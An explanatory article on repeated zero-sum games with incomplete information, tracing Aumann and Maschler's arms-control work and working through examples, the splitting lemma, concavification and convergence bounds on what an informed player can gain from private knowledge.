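# Repeated games with incomplete information and the cost of using private knowledge

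## What dilemma does private knowledge create in a repeated game?

A repeated game with incomplete information is a mathematical model of a long contest in which at least one side does not know exactly what is at stake. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the simplest version, two opponents meet round after round. One knows a fact that affects what each outcome is worth. The other knows only how probable that fact is, and watches what the first does. Renault (2008) gives several examples in the survey *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*: firms that do not know their rivals' production costs, traders who bargain over an asset of uncertain final value, and a conflict in which one side may have a particular type of weapon or be able to read the other side's messages.

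In each of these cases, the knowledge is useful only if its owner acts on it, and other people can see the action. A firm with unusually low costs can undercut its rival today, but the rival can then draw conclusions about those costs from the price. The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this problem in the 1960s while working on disarmament.

### Origin in arms control

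In the early 1960s Oskar Morgenstern, co-author of the founding book of game theory, and Harold Kuhn set up a consulting firm in Princeton called Mathematica, unrelated to the later software. In *An interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2006), Aumann describes the firm's work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The first project began in 1964 and concerned inspection, where the inspected side may want to hide what it is doing. A second, larger project began in 1965 and concerned the Geneva disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

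The Agency had practical reasons to be interested. Its own history of the years from November 1963 to January 1969, *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, records that by the end of 1963 the goal of general and complete disarmament had given way in practice to a "long, slow process of negotiating single measures". Much of the Agency's research concerned verification, including whether a country could evade production limits by secretly building a missile force. A small part was basic research on how advanced mathematics, including game theory, might serve arms control. According to the publisher's summary of *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995), which later collected the work, the mathematicians were to study the narrower problem of gradual disarmament when neither side could tell what a given agreement would be worth to it, because neither knew the other's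 arsenal or its technology for producing weapons.

Aumann told Hart that he and Maschler were struck by how the negotiations took place again and again. A theory of repeated games already existed, and Aumann had contributed to it in 1959. It explained how the prospect of future meetings can make it worthwhile to cooperate today, but its players all knew what game they were playing, and the negotiators at Geneva did not. A proposal from the American side might influence what the Soviet side believed about American weapons, and so what it would do in later rounds. To analyse this, Aumann and Maschler could draw on a second theory, which Harsanyi, a member of the same Mathematica project, was then creating. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967) showed how to analyse a game whose players are uncertain about the payoffs, or about what the others know, by giving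 each player probabilities for the unknown facts. Sorin's *Reviews and Comments*, a review of the 1995 book, describes the new model as a product of these two theories.

The results went to the Agency in reports dated 1966, 1967 and 1968. Richard Stearns, who joined the project shortly after the others, wrote one of the 1967 chapters alone, on a formal measure of the information in a player's strategy. He also wrote a 1968 chapter with Aumann and Maschler on players whose interests are not completely opposed. The reports went unpublished for decades. Enthusiasts passed around mimeographed copies, and Sorin recalls that he could read three of the reports in 1978 only because a colleague gave him his own copies. MIT Press published five of the chapters as a book in 1995, with long postscripts on later findings by others. INFORMS, on its page *Michael B. Maschler*, lists the book as a winner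 of that year's Lanchester Prize.

Aumann shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with Thomas Schelling. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), gives most weight to Aumann's work on long-term cooperation and presents the theory of concealed information as an extension of it. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that he won the prize for the arms control reports.

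The model that became standard is much simpler than the Geneva talks. In it, only one side has a secret, and the two sides' interests are directly opposed.

### Payoff tables, mixed strategies and the value

Game theorists describe a single round, which they call the stage game, by a payoff table. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2, at the same moment, chooses a column. The number in the cell where they meet is the payoff to player 1. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single number per cell is enough: player 1 wants it to be large and player 2 wants it to be small. Take this table, which both players know:

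| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

If player 1 always plays Top, player 2 will answer with Right and player 1 earns nothing. If player 1 always plays Bottom, player 2 will answer with Left and player 1 also earns nothing. Player 1 does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with probabilities it sets itself. If it tosses a fair coin between Top and Bottom, it earns 1/2 on average whichever column player 2 picks. Player 2 can also toss a fair coin, and then player 1 earns 1/2 on average whichever row it picks. So player 1 can guarantee an average of 1/2 and player 2 can keep it from averaging more, which makes 1/2 the value of the game. By the minmax theorem, every zero-sum game with finitely many rows and columns has a value once the players may randomise.

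The definition of the value requires a guarantee to hold against the worst that player 2 could do, including what player 2 would do if it knew player 1's strategy but not how the coin will fall. A plan that succeeds only if player 2 doesn't figure it out therefore guarantees nothing.

### The standard model

Aumann and Maschler replace the one known table with several possible tables of the same size. The state is the fact that determines which table applies. With two states, a and b, the game runs as follows.

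1. Chance draws the state once, at the start. It is a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. Both players know p and both know what the two tables look like.
2. Player 1 learns the state and player 2 does not. Player 1 is therefore the informed player and player 2 the uninformed player.
3. In every round player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, simultaneously, and the table for the true state determines the payoff.
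4. Both players then see which row and which column came up. They do not see the payoff.
5. The next round uses the same table, because the state never changes.

In step 4, each player sees the other's action after every round, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. Player 2 cannot see the payoff because it can reveal the state however carefully player 1 behaves, and the model is meant to isolate what player 1's actions reveal. Renault mentions a real case of this kind, in which traders see every purchase and sale of an asset but do not know who is making money until its final value is revealed at the end.

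The players care about their average payoff per round over a long game. In Renault's definition, player 1 can guarantee an amount v if, for any margin however small, it has a single strategy that secures at least v minus that margin in every sufficiently long game, whatever player 2 does. Player 1 therefore doesn't need to know in advance how long the game will last, provided it is long enough. Player 2 can hold player 1 to v if, for any such margin, it has a single strategy that keeps player 1's average payoff to at most v plus that margin in every sufficiently long game, whatever player 1 does. If both conditions hold for the same v, then v is the value of the long game.

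### What an action gives away

Player 2 starts with a prior probability p that the state is a. After seeing an action, it uses Bayes' rule to update this prior to a posterior probability.

Suppose that p is 1/2, and that player 1's strategy is to play Top with probability 4/5 in state a and with probability 2/5 in state b. Imagine 100 such contests. In about 50 of them the state is a, and player 1 opens with Top in 40 of those. In the other 50 the state is b, and it opens with Top in 20. So Top comes up 60 times, and in 40 of the 60 the state is a. A player 2 who sees Top should raise its probability for state a from 1/2 to 2/3. Bottom comes up 40 times, and the state is a in only 10 of those, so a player 2 who sees Bottom should lower it to 1/4. As a formula, if player 1 plays Top with probability x in state a and y in state b, then

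posterior of a after Top = px / (px + (1 − p)y).

Player 2 needs to know x and y for this calculation, since they describe how player 1 behaves in each state. A guarantee in the strict sense must hold even if player 2 has that knowledge.

The formula also shows when an action reveals nothing. Unless player 2 is already certain of the state, the posterior equals the prior only if x equals y. The same holds for every other action, so player 2 learns nothing only when player 1 plays each row with the same probability in both states. This is non-revealing play, and under perfect monitoring it means that player 1 acts as if he had never learned the state. To use his knowledge, player 1 must play differently in the two states, and any difference changes player 2's belief. Renault calls this the dilemma of the informed player.

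### The hiding game

How much the dilemma costs depends on the tables. The following example, which Renault includes among the elementary ones and which one may call the hiding game, has two equally likely states:

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In state a, player 1 earns something only if it plays Top and player 2 plays Left. In state b, it earns something only if it plays Bottom and player 2 plays Right. The obvious way to use knowledge of the state is to play Top in state a and Bottom in state b.

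In the first round this works well, because player 2 has seen nothing yet and can only guess. If player 2 plays Left, player 1 earns 1 in state a and 0 in state b. If player 2 plays Right, these payoffs are reversed. Since the states are equally likely, player 1 earns 1/2 on average whatever player 2 does, which is the most it could get in a one-round game.

After the first round, player 2 knows the state. If it saw Top, its posterior for state a is 1, so it plays Right from then on, and in state a both cells of the Right column contain 0. If it saw Bottom, it plays Left from then on, and in state b both cells of the Left column contain 0. Changing rows doesn't help player 1, so it earns 1/2 in the first round and 0 in every later round.

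Now suppose that player 1 ignores what it knows. From player 2's point of view each cell is then worth the average of its two possible payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1/2 |

This is the coin-tossing table from before with every number halved, so its value is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Player 1 tosses a fair coin in each round, whatever the state, and earns 1/4 on average against either column. Player 2 learns nothing from the rows it sees, so in round 1,000 its posterior is still 1/2 and player 1 still earns 1/4. An informed player who plays this way earns exactly what an uninformed one would.

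| Rounds played | Average per round, using the knowledge at once | Average per round, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Using the knowledge at once and ignoring it earn the same total over two rounds, and ignoring it earns more over three or more. Discounting reverses this only if it is steep. Suppose the first round has weight λ in the total and each later round has 1 − λ times the weight of the round before, so that the weights add up to 1. Using the knowledge at once then earns λ/2, and ignoring it earns 1/4 as before. Using it is better only if λ exceeds 1/2, which means that the first round counts for more than all later rounds together.

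The example also shows why player 2 must not see the payoffs. The payoff for Top with Left is 1 in state a and 0 in state b, and the payoff for Bottom with Right is 0 in state a and 1 in state b, so seeing the payoff in either cell would reveal the state. When both players toss fair coins, one of these two cells comes up in half of all rounds. Player 2 would therefore learn the state after two rounds on average, even though player 1 ignores the state when choosing moves.

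When Hart asked Aumann for the big insight of the theory, Aumann warned that any short summary misleads, then said that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it". In the hiding game, using the knowledge once makes it worthless. Renault reports that player 1 can do no better than 1/4 a round in this game over a long contest. The balance between using and hiding the knowledge is different with other payoff tables, because what player 1 loses by revealing the state depends on what player 2 can do once it knows the state.

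Player 1 can also use only part of its knowledge. The strategy from the Bayes' rule example, with Top at 4/5 in state a and 2/5 in state b, guarantees 0.3 in the first round of the hiding game. That is more than the 0.25 from ignoring the state and less than the 0.5 from following it, and it leaves player 2 with a belief of 2/3 or 1/4 instead of certainty. If player 1 knows which round is the last, it can toss coins until then and use its knowledge once, when player 2 can no longer respond.

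## When should an informed player use, hide or partly reveal what it knows?

In the hiding game, player 1 does best over a long contest if it ignores what it knows. With other payoff tables, it does best by using its knowledge fully, and with some, by using it partly, so that player 2 is better informed but still unsure. Aumann and Maschler showed that these cases can be told apart with a single function, which gives, for each belief player 2 might hold, the amount player 1 can earn without using its knowledge.

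### The average game

Let p be the probability that player 2 gives state a. When player 1 ignores the state, each cell is worth the average of its payoffs in states a and b, weighted by p and 1 − p. The table of these averages is the average game. Its value, u(p), is the most that player 1 can guarantee per round by non-revealing play.

The average game of the hiding game looks like this at a general belief p:

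| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | p | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 − p |

If player 1 plays Top with probability 1 − p, it gets p(1 − p) on average against either column. Player 2 can limit player 1 to the same amount by playing Left with probability 1 − p. So u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2, as before, and only 0.09 at p = 0.9. At p = 0 and p = 1 it is 0, because player 2 then knows the state and picks the column that gives player 1 nothing.

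We work out u at every belief, not just at the prior, because player 1 can change player 2's belief. After such a change, u at the new belief is what player 1 can earn per round from then on if it reveals nothing more.

### Knowledge that costs nothing to use

Renault calls the simplest example in his survey trivial, but it is useful as a contrast. We will call it the "open game."

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
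|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 should play Top in state a and Bottom in state b, in every round. It then always earns 0, the highest payoff in either table. Player 2 learns the state after one round but can't benefit from knowing it, since the whole Top row is 0 in state a and the whole Bottom row is 0 in state b.

If player 1 ignored the state, the average game would have −(1 − p) in the cell for Top and Left, −p in the cell for Bottom and Right, and 0 elsewhere. Its best strategy would be to play Top with probability p, which gives u(p) = −p(1 − p). With equally likely states, it would lose an average of 1/4 per round by hiding the state, even though revealing it would do player 1 no harm.

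Tomala (2021) gives an even simpler example in the lecture slides *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*. Whatever player 2 does, player 1's payoff in state a is 1 from Top and 0 from Bottom, and in state b these payoffs are reversed. Player 1 gets 1 a round by choosing Top in state a and Bottom in state b, but only the larger of p and 1 − p by ignoring the state.

### A game that calls for a hint

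In Renault's third example, which one may call the hinting game, player 2 has three columns. The states are again equally likely.

| | a: Left | a: Middle | a: Right | b: Left | b: Middle | b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Left is a bet on state b, and Middle is a bet on state a. Player 2 loses nothing if the bet is right and 4 if it is wrong. Player 1's choice of row matters only if player 2 plays Right. In that case, player 1 gains 2 from Top in state a and loses 2 in state b, and Bottom does the reverse.

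If player 1 follows the state, playing Top in a and Bottom in b, it earns an average of 2 in the first round against any column. But its row reveals the state, so from the second round on player 2 plays Middle in state a or Left in state b and loses nothing. If player 1 ignores the state, player 2 loses an average of 2 with Left or Middle but 0 with Right, because either row matches the state only half the time. Player 2 therefore plays Right in every round. Over a long contest, player 1's average payoff per round tends to 0 whether it fully uses or fully hides what it knows.

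Renault's strategy earns 1. Before the first round, player 1 draws one of the two rows at random, with probability 3/4 of drawing Top in state a and 1/4 in state b. It then plays that row in every round, whatever player 2 does.

To check this, imagine 80 contests, 40 in each state. Player 1 draws Top in 30 of the contests in state a and in 10 of those in state b. So player 2 sees Top in 40 contests, and in 30 of them the state is a, which puts its posterior at 3/4. Each column then costs it the following per round:

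- Left costs 4 in 30 contests out of 40, an average of 3.
- Middle costs 4 in the other 10, an average of 1.
- Right costs 2 in 30 contests and gains 2 in 10, an average cost of 1.

After Bottom, the posterior probability of state a is 1/4, and the same calculation gives expected payoffs of 1 for Left, 3 for Middle and 1 for Right. Player 2 cannot push the expected payoff below 1 in either case, so player 1 is guaranteed at least 1 per round, including the first.

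Player 2 would lose nothing by answering Top with Middle if the state were certainly a, but the state is b one time in four, and player 2 then loses 4. Playing Right loses nothing on average when player 1's row is a guess, but it does lose on average when the row fits the state three times out of four.

Player 2 can't do better by knowing the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, because the calculation already assumes that it knows them. Player 1 also doesn't need player 2 to reason well, because player 2 loses at least 1 whichever column it chooses. Drawing the wrong conclusion from the row therefore can't reduce player 2's loss.

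The guarantee depends a good deal on the strength of the hint. If player 1 draws Top with probability x in state a and 1 − x in state b, and keeps to the row it draws as before, the posterior probability of the more likely state is x. The guarantee then changes with x as follows.

| x, the chance that the row fits the state | Guarantee per round over a long contest |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no hint) | 0 |
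| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 (full use) | 0 |

Below 3/4, player 2 loses least by playing Right, and above 3/4, by betting on the state that the row suggests.

Player 1 must also draw the row only once. If it drew again each round with the same probabilities, player 2 could count how often each row came up and would become almost certain of the state. Most of the loss occurs within two rounds. Two Tops in a row raise the posterior for state a to 9/10, while one Top and one Bottom bring it back to 1/2. If player 1 ignored its knowledge after those two rounds, it could guarantee only 0.25 a round on average.

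### How to move a belief to a chosen place

The probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 come from working backwards from the beliefs player 1 wants player 2 to hold. At belief p, the average game of the hinting game has 4p in both cells of Left, 4(1 − p) in both cells of Middle, and, in Right, 4p − 2 for Top and 2 − 4p for Bottom. Player 1 picks the row with the larger number in Right, and player 2 then picks the column that gives player 1 the least. So u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and the larger of 4p − 2 and 2 − 4p. This is 0 at the prior of 1/2 but 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, so player 1 would like player 2 to hold one of those two beliefs.

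Bayes' rule limits how player 1's actions can change player 2's beliefs. The posteriors, weighted by how often each one occurs, must average to the prior. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, player 2's belief went to 2/3 with probability 0.6 and to 1/4 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 equals the prior of 1/2. Player 1 therefore cannot make player 2 more confident of state a on average, so if some actions raise the belief, others must lower it.

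The splitting lemma states that there is no other limit. Take any posteriors p₁, …, pₘ and any positive probabilities λ₁, …, λₘ that add up to 1, and suppose that they average to the prior:

λ₁p₁ + … + λₘpₘ = p.

Then player 1 can choose among m signals so that signal s occurs with probability λₛ and moves player 2's belief to pₛ.

The proof consists of writing down the strategy and checking it. For a prior strictly between 0 and 1, player 1 sends signal s

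- in state a with probability λₛpₛ / p,
- in state b with probability λₛ(1 − pₛ) / (1 − p).

In state a these probabilities add up to 1, because the terms λₛpₛ add up to p. In state b they add up to 1 as well, because the terms λₛ(1 − pₛ) add up to 1 − p. The overall probability of signal s is

p × λₛpₛ / p + (1 − p) × λₛ(1 − pₛ) / (1 − p) = λₛpₛ + λₛ(1 − pₛ) = λₛ.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of state a after signal s is the joint probability of a and s divided by the total probability of s, which is λₛpₛ / λₛ = pₛ.

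In the hinting game the prior is 1/2 and the desired posteriors are 3/4 and 1/4, so each posterior must occur with probability 1/2. The formula gives Top a probability of (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4 in state a and (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2) = 1/4 in state b. These are the probabilities in Renault's strategy.

Player 1 can induce the same two posteriors from other priors. If p is 0.4, the posteriors must average to 0.4, so the belief 3/4 must occur with probability 0.3 and the belief 1/4 with probability 0.7. Player 1 should then draw Top with probability 0.3 × 0.75 / 0.4 = 0.5625 in state a and 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.125 in state b, which still guarantees it 1.

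The proof also works with more than two states. A belief is then a list of probabilities, one for each state, and the same formula applies to each entry. With three states, each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. Player 1 can split a prior into three posteriors if the prior lies inside the smaller triangle whose corners are those posteriors.

Player 1 signals through its actions. With two rows, it can send one of two signals in one round, or one of eight by playing a sequence of rows over three rounds. Forges (2019), in the essay *Games with incomplete information*, points out that when players care about their long-run average payoff, these few opening moves have almost no effect on it.

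### Reading the answer off a graph

If player 1 moves player 2's belief from a prior p to p₁, …, pₘ with probabilities λ₁, …, λₘ and reveals nothing afterwards, it earns λ₁u(p₁) + … + λₘu(pₘ) per round. The most it can earn from any such split is cav u(p), where "cav" is short for concavification. Equivalently, cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph, called a chord, never passes above the graph.

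With two states, one can find cav u by drawing the graph of u, with the belief p on the horizontal axis from 0 to 1. The graph of cav u has the shape of a string fixed to the two ends of the curve and pulled tight over the top. The string lies on the curve in some places and runs above it in others, in a straight line between two points on the curve.

If the string touches the curve directly above the prior, player 1 should reveal nothing. If the string passes above the curve there, player 1 should reveal information that moves player 2's belief to one of the two points where that straight piece of string meets the curve. In both cases, player 1's payoff is the height of the string at the prior.

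For the hinting game, the graph of u has the shape of a letter M, and the string runs flat between the two peaks:

| Belief p | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(p) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cav u(p) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the hiding game, u is concave, so cav u = u and player 1 gains nothing from any split of player 2's beliefs. In the open game, u is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, so cav u is the straight line joining those two endpoints. Player 2 is certain of the state at each endpoint, so the optimal split is full revelation.

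*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2009, journal version 2011) uses the same construction for a sender who decides what a receiver will learn. In its example, a judge initially thinks guilt is 30 percent likely, and a prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report every finding. By choosing an investigation that leaves the judge's belief in guilt at either 0 or 1/2, the prosecutor can get her to convict 60 percent of defendants. The sender can commit to the investigation before anyone knows the state, whereas player 1, as Forges stresses, already knows the state and cannot commit to a lottery.

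### Why player 1 can guarantee cav u(p)

Tomala's proof shows that player 1 can start to earn without first sacrificing rounds to send its signal, and that the guarantee holds for a game of any length.

Suppose first that player 1 can send player 2 a message before the first round. Player 1 picks the best split of the prior and uses the splitting lemma to choose a message s. Player 2 reads the message and updates its belief to pₛ. Player 1 then plays the optimal mixed strategy of the average game at pₛ in every round, using the same strategy in both states. This guarantees player 1 u(pₛ) per round after message s, and cav u(p) when averaged over the messages.

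If player 1 chooses the message in the same way but keeps it private, player 2 cannot hold player 1 to less than before, because player 2 could already have ignored the message when it was public. A message that only player 1 sees is a private coin toss, which the original game allows. Player 1 can therefore guarantee cav u(p) in the original game too, from the first round.

In the hinting game, player 1 plays Top after one private message and Bottom after the other, so player 2 can tell the message from the public row. In games where player 1's best play after different messages overlaps, player 2 may need many rounds to work out which message player 1 drew, and that delay can only help player 1.

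The guarantee is an average over the states, and player 1 may do worse than cav u(p) in one of them. If player 2 answers Top with Middle and Bottom with Right in the hinting game, player 1 averages −0.5 in state a and 2.5 in state b, for an overall average of 1. In state a, player 1 might regret having drawn Bottom, but if it overruled such draws, it would no longer be following the strategy that secures the guarantee.

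A more careful player 2 tosses a fair coin between Middle and Right after Top, and between Left and Right after Bottom. Player 1 then earns exactly 1 in either state with either row, as long as it sticks to that row, so it gains nothing by overruling the draw.

Aumann and Maschler also proved that player 1 cannot guarantee more than cav u(p) in a long game, so cav u(p) is the game's value.

### The shape of u decides

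Forges's slides *Fifty six years of cheap talk* describe the method in two steps. The first is to work out what happens at every belief if the informed player reveals nothing. The second is to let that player use its early actions to choose among those beliefs, which helps the player only where the graph of u lies below a chord.

If u is concave throughout, as in the hiding game, player 1 should hide, because any split moves player 2's belief to values where u is lower on average than at the original belief. In the Bayes' rule example, partial use of the knowledge produces beliefs of 2/3 and 1/4, where u is 2/9 and 3/16. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these average about 0.208 for each later round in which player 1 hides, compared with 0.25 if it had hidden from the start. Player 1 therefore gains 0.05 in the first round but loses about 0.042 in every round after that.

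If u is convex, meaning it lies on or below all its chords, player 1 can use its knowledge freely. If u is neither convex nor concave, player 1 should reveal just enough to move player 2's belief to one end or the other of the highest chord above the prior. Finding that chord requires looking at the whole graph, because u can be concave near the prior and still lie well below a line between two distant peaks. Player 1 should then reveal enough to move the belief that far, even though revealing only a little would hurt it.

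How player 1 should use its knowledge depends as much on the prior as on the payoff tables. At p = 0.1 in the hinting game, u and cav u are both 0.4, so player 1 should not give a hint. Player 2 already thinks state b very likely and plays Left, so it loses 4 in one case out of ten whatever row player 1 chooses. Player 1 gains nothing from its knowledge here, even if the game lasts only one round.

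Renault lists the value of a piece of information among the natural questions for the theory. In a long contest, player 1 can guarantee cav u(p) per round if it knows the state, but only u(p) if, like player 2, it does not. Knowing the state is therefore worth cav u(p) − u(p) per round. With equally likely states, the examples compare as follows.

| Game | Ignore the state: u(1/2) | Reveal it fully, after the first round | Best long-run guarantee: cav u(1/2) | Worth of the knowledge per round |
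|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open game | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Hiding game | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Hinting game | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before a very long hiding game, player 1 should pay almost nothing per round to learn the secret. Before a very long hinting game, it should pay up to 1 per round, even though both of the obvious ways to use the secret earn nothing in the long run.

### Why there is no need to leak slowly

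Player 1 gains nothing by revealing its knowledge in stages. In the hinting game, it could first move player 2's belief from 1/2 to 3/8 or 5/8, and some rounds later to 1/4 or 3/4. Player 2 would still end up at 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, as after a single draw, but until then player 1 could guarantee only 0.5 a round by hiding, instead of the 1 it can guarantee at 1/4 or 3/4. Any gradual revelation eventually leads to a spread of beliefs that averages to the prior, and by the splitting lemma player 1 can produce that spread at once.

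Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan show in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) that this holds beyond average payoffs. They allow any bounded payoff that doesn't change when a finite number of rounds are played differently. An investor might care about how much profits fluctuate as well as how high they are, and a research team might care about whether breakthroughs come more often than some threshold. The most that player 1 can guarantee is still cav u(p), where u is now the value of the whole long game with neither player informed. Player 1 still needs to release information only once, at the start.

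The result does not cover discounted payoffs, because they give the early rounds a fixed share of the total. With average payoffs, player 2 has a single strategy that holds player 1 down to about cav u(p) whatever player 1 does. With the more general payoffs, however, player 2 may need to know player 1's strategy to choose its reply. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game in which no single strategy of player 2 is enough, so the game has no value.

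## Why can the informed player not do better in the long run?

Player 1 can guarantee cav u(p) by splitting player 2's belief once and revealing nothing more after that. Aumann and Maschler proved that any plan's per-round gain over cav u(p) shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, even if player 1 uses only a little of the knowledge in each round to avoid revealing enough for player 2 to profit.

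Let v_n(p) be the value per round of the game repeated n times. This game is finite, so by the minmax theorem its value is the same whichever player announces a strategy first. We can therefore bound v_n(p) from above by letting player 1 announce any strategy and then finding a reply that limits player 1's payoff. In the proof Renault presents, player 2 updates its belief after every round and plays its best mixed strategy in the average game at that belief.

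### Today's belief is the average of tomorrow's

The posteriors after one action average to the prior, and the same is true from each round to the next. Suppose player 1 redraws its row in every round of the hinting game and the first row was Top, so player 2's belief in state a is now 3/4. The next row is Top with probability 5/8, which raises the belief to 9/10, or Bottom with probability 3/8, which lowers it to 1/2. The average is 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4, which is player 2's current belief.

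A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and the property limits what player 1 can gain by spreading beliefs out over time. Because cav u is concave, its average over the next round's possible beliefs is at most its value at the current belief. Since u never lies above cav u, the average of u over the beliefs that player 2 might hold in any later round is at most cav u(p). Player 1 can earn more than that in a round only by using its knowledge in that round.

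### Using the knowledge and revealing it are the same quantity

Suppose that in some round player 2 believes the state is a with probability p, and that player 1 plays Top with probability x in state a and y in state b. Player 2 then expects Top with probability m = px + (1 − p)y. If player 1 played Top with probability m in both states, it would be hiding its knowledge. The distance of x and y from m therefore measures how much player 1 uses that knowledge.

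After Top, the belief in state a moves from p to px/m. This happens with probability m, so it contributes

m × |px/m − p| = p × |x − m|

to the expected movement of the belief. The left side is the size of a change in belief, weighted by how often it occurs. The right side is the distance between play in state a and average play, weighted by the probability of state a. The same calculation works for every row and every state, and adding up the results gives

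expected movement of the belief = expected distance of play from average play.

Here the movement is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all states, and the distance is the sum of the differences in the probabilities of all rows.

The Bayes' rule example, where player 1 plays Top with probability 4/5 in state a and 2/5 in state b, can serve as a check. Top comes up with probability 0.6 and changes the probability of each state by 1/6, for a total movement of 1/3. Bottom comes up with probability 0.4 and changes each by 1/4, for a total movement of 1/2. The expected movement is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4. In either state, player 1's probabilities for Top and Bottom each differ from their averages of 0.6 and 0.4 by 0.2, and these differences also add up to 0.4. So Aumann's remark that one cannot use information in the long run without revealing it has an exact counterpart in every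 round.

The payoff follows from this. Against average play, player 2's reply holds player 1 to u at the current belief. Actual play differs from average play, but each unit of difference can change the payoff by at most M, the largest payoff in the tables when one ignores minus signs. So in every round,

expected payoff ≤ u(current belief) + M × expected movement of the belief.

In the hiding game M is 1, so the informed player in the example could earn at most 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 in the first round. The player actually earns 0.35 if player 2 tosses a fair coin. The bound is loose, but the proof requires only that it falls as movement becomes small.

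### How far beliefs can move

A belief can wander up and down for ever, so it's not obvious that its movement must become small. The proof gets around this by looking at squares. Write p_t for the belief in state a after t rounds. Because today's belief is the average of tomorrow's, the average squared change from one round to the next equals the increase in the average square of the belief:

average of (p_{t+1} − p_t)² = average of p_{t+1}² − average of p_t².

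When we sum this over n rounds, everything on the right cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves the average of p_n² minus p². A number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, and the average of p_n is p, so the total is at most p − p² = p(1 − p). If the states are equally likely, this bound is 1/4, however many rounds there are. Revealing the state at once reaches the bound in one round, because the belief jumps by 1/2 and the square of 1/2 is 1/4.

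If n movements have a fixed total of squares, their sum is largest when all of them are equal. The average movement per round is therefore at most √(p(1 − p)) / √n for each state. Combining this with the ceiling on the payoff gives

v_n(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M × [√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + … + √(p_K(1 − p_K))] / √n,

where p₁, …, p_K are the prior probabilities of the K states.

With two equally likely states, each square root is 1/2, so the bracketed sum is 1 and player 1's average payoff per round can exceed cav u(p) by at most M/√n.

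| Rounds | Most that player 1 can gain above cav u | Ceiling in the hiding game (M = 1) | Ceiling in the hinting game (M = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | M/10 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | M/100 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 1,000,000 | M/1,000 | 0.251 | 1.004 |

A more lopsided prior lowers the ceiling. At p = 0.9 the sum is 0.6 instead of 1, because player 2 has less left to learn. Subtracting the same constant from every payoff can also lower the ceiling, because it can reduce M while shifting v_n and cav u equally. In the hiding game, subtracting 1/2 makes the payoffs run from −1/2 to 1/2 and reduces M from 1 to 1/2. After adding the 1/2 back, the ceiling for 100 rounds is 0.30 instead of 0.35.

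These are averages per round. Over the whole game, the bound allows a total gain of M√n, which is 10M in 100 rounds and 100M in 10,000. The bound therefore lets the total benefit of secrecy keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

### The same limit as an information budget

Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities*, reaches a similar bound by counting information. He measures player 2's uncertainty by its entropy,

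H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when player 2 is certain of the state. For two equally likely states it is ln 2, or about 0.693, which is the same amount of uncertainty as one bit.

Each of player 1's actions reduces this entropy by some amount on average. Over the whole game the reductions cannot add up to more than H(p), because player 2 cannot learn more about the state than there is to know. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then links information to movement: if a round reveals an amount I, the expected movement of the belief is at most √(2I). The total movement is greatest when player 1 spreads the budget evenly, with H(p)/n in each round. It is then at most √(2nH(p)), so

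v_n(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M × √(2H(p)/n).

In the Bayes' rule example, the informed player reveals 0.086 nats of information in the first round, about an eighth of the budget. By Pinsker's inequality, that amount can move beliefs by at most 0.415, and the actual movement is 0.4.

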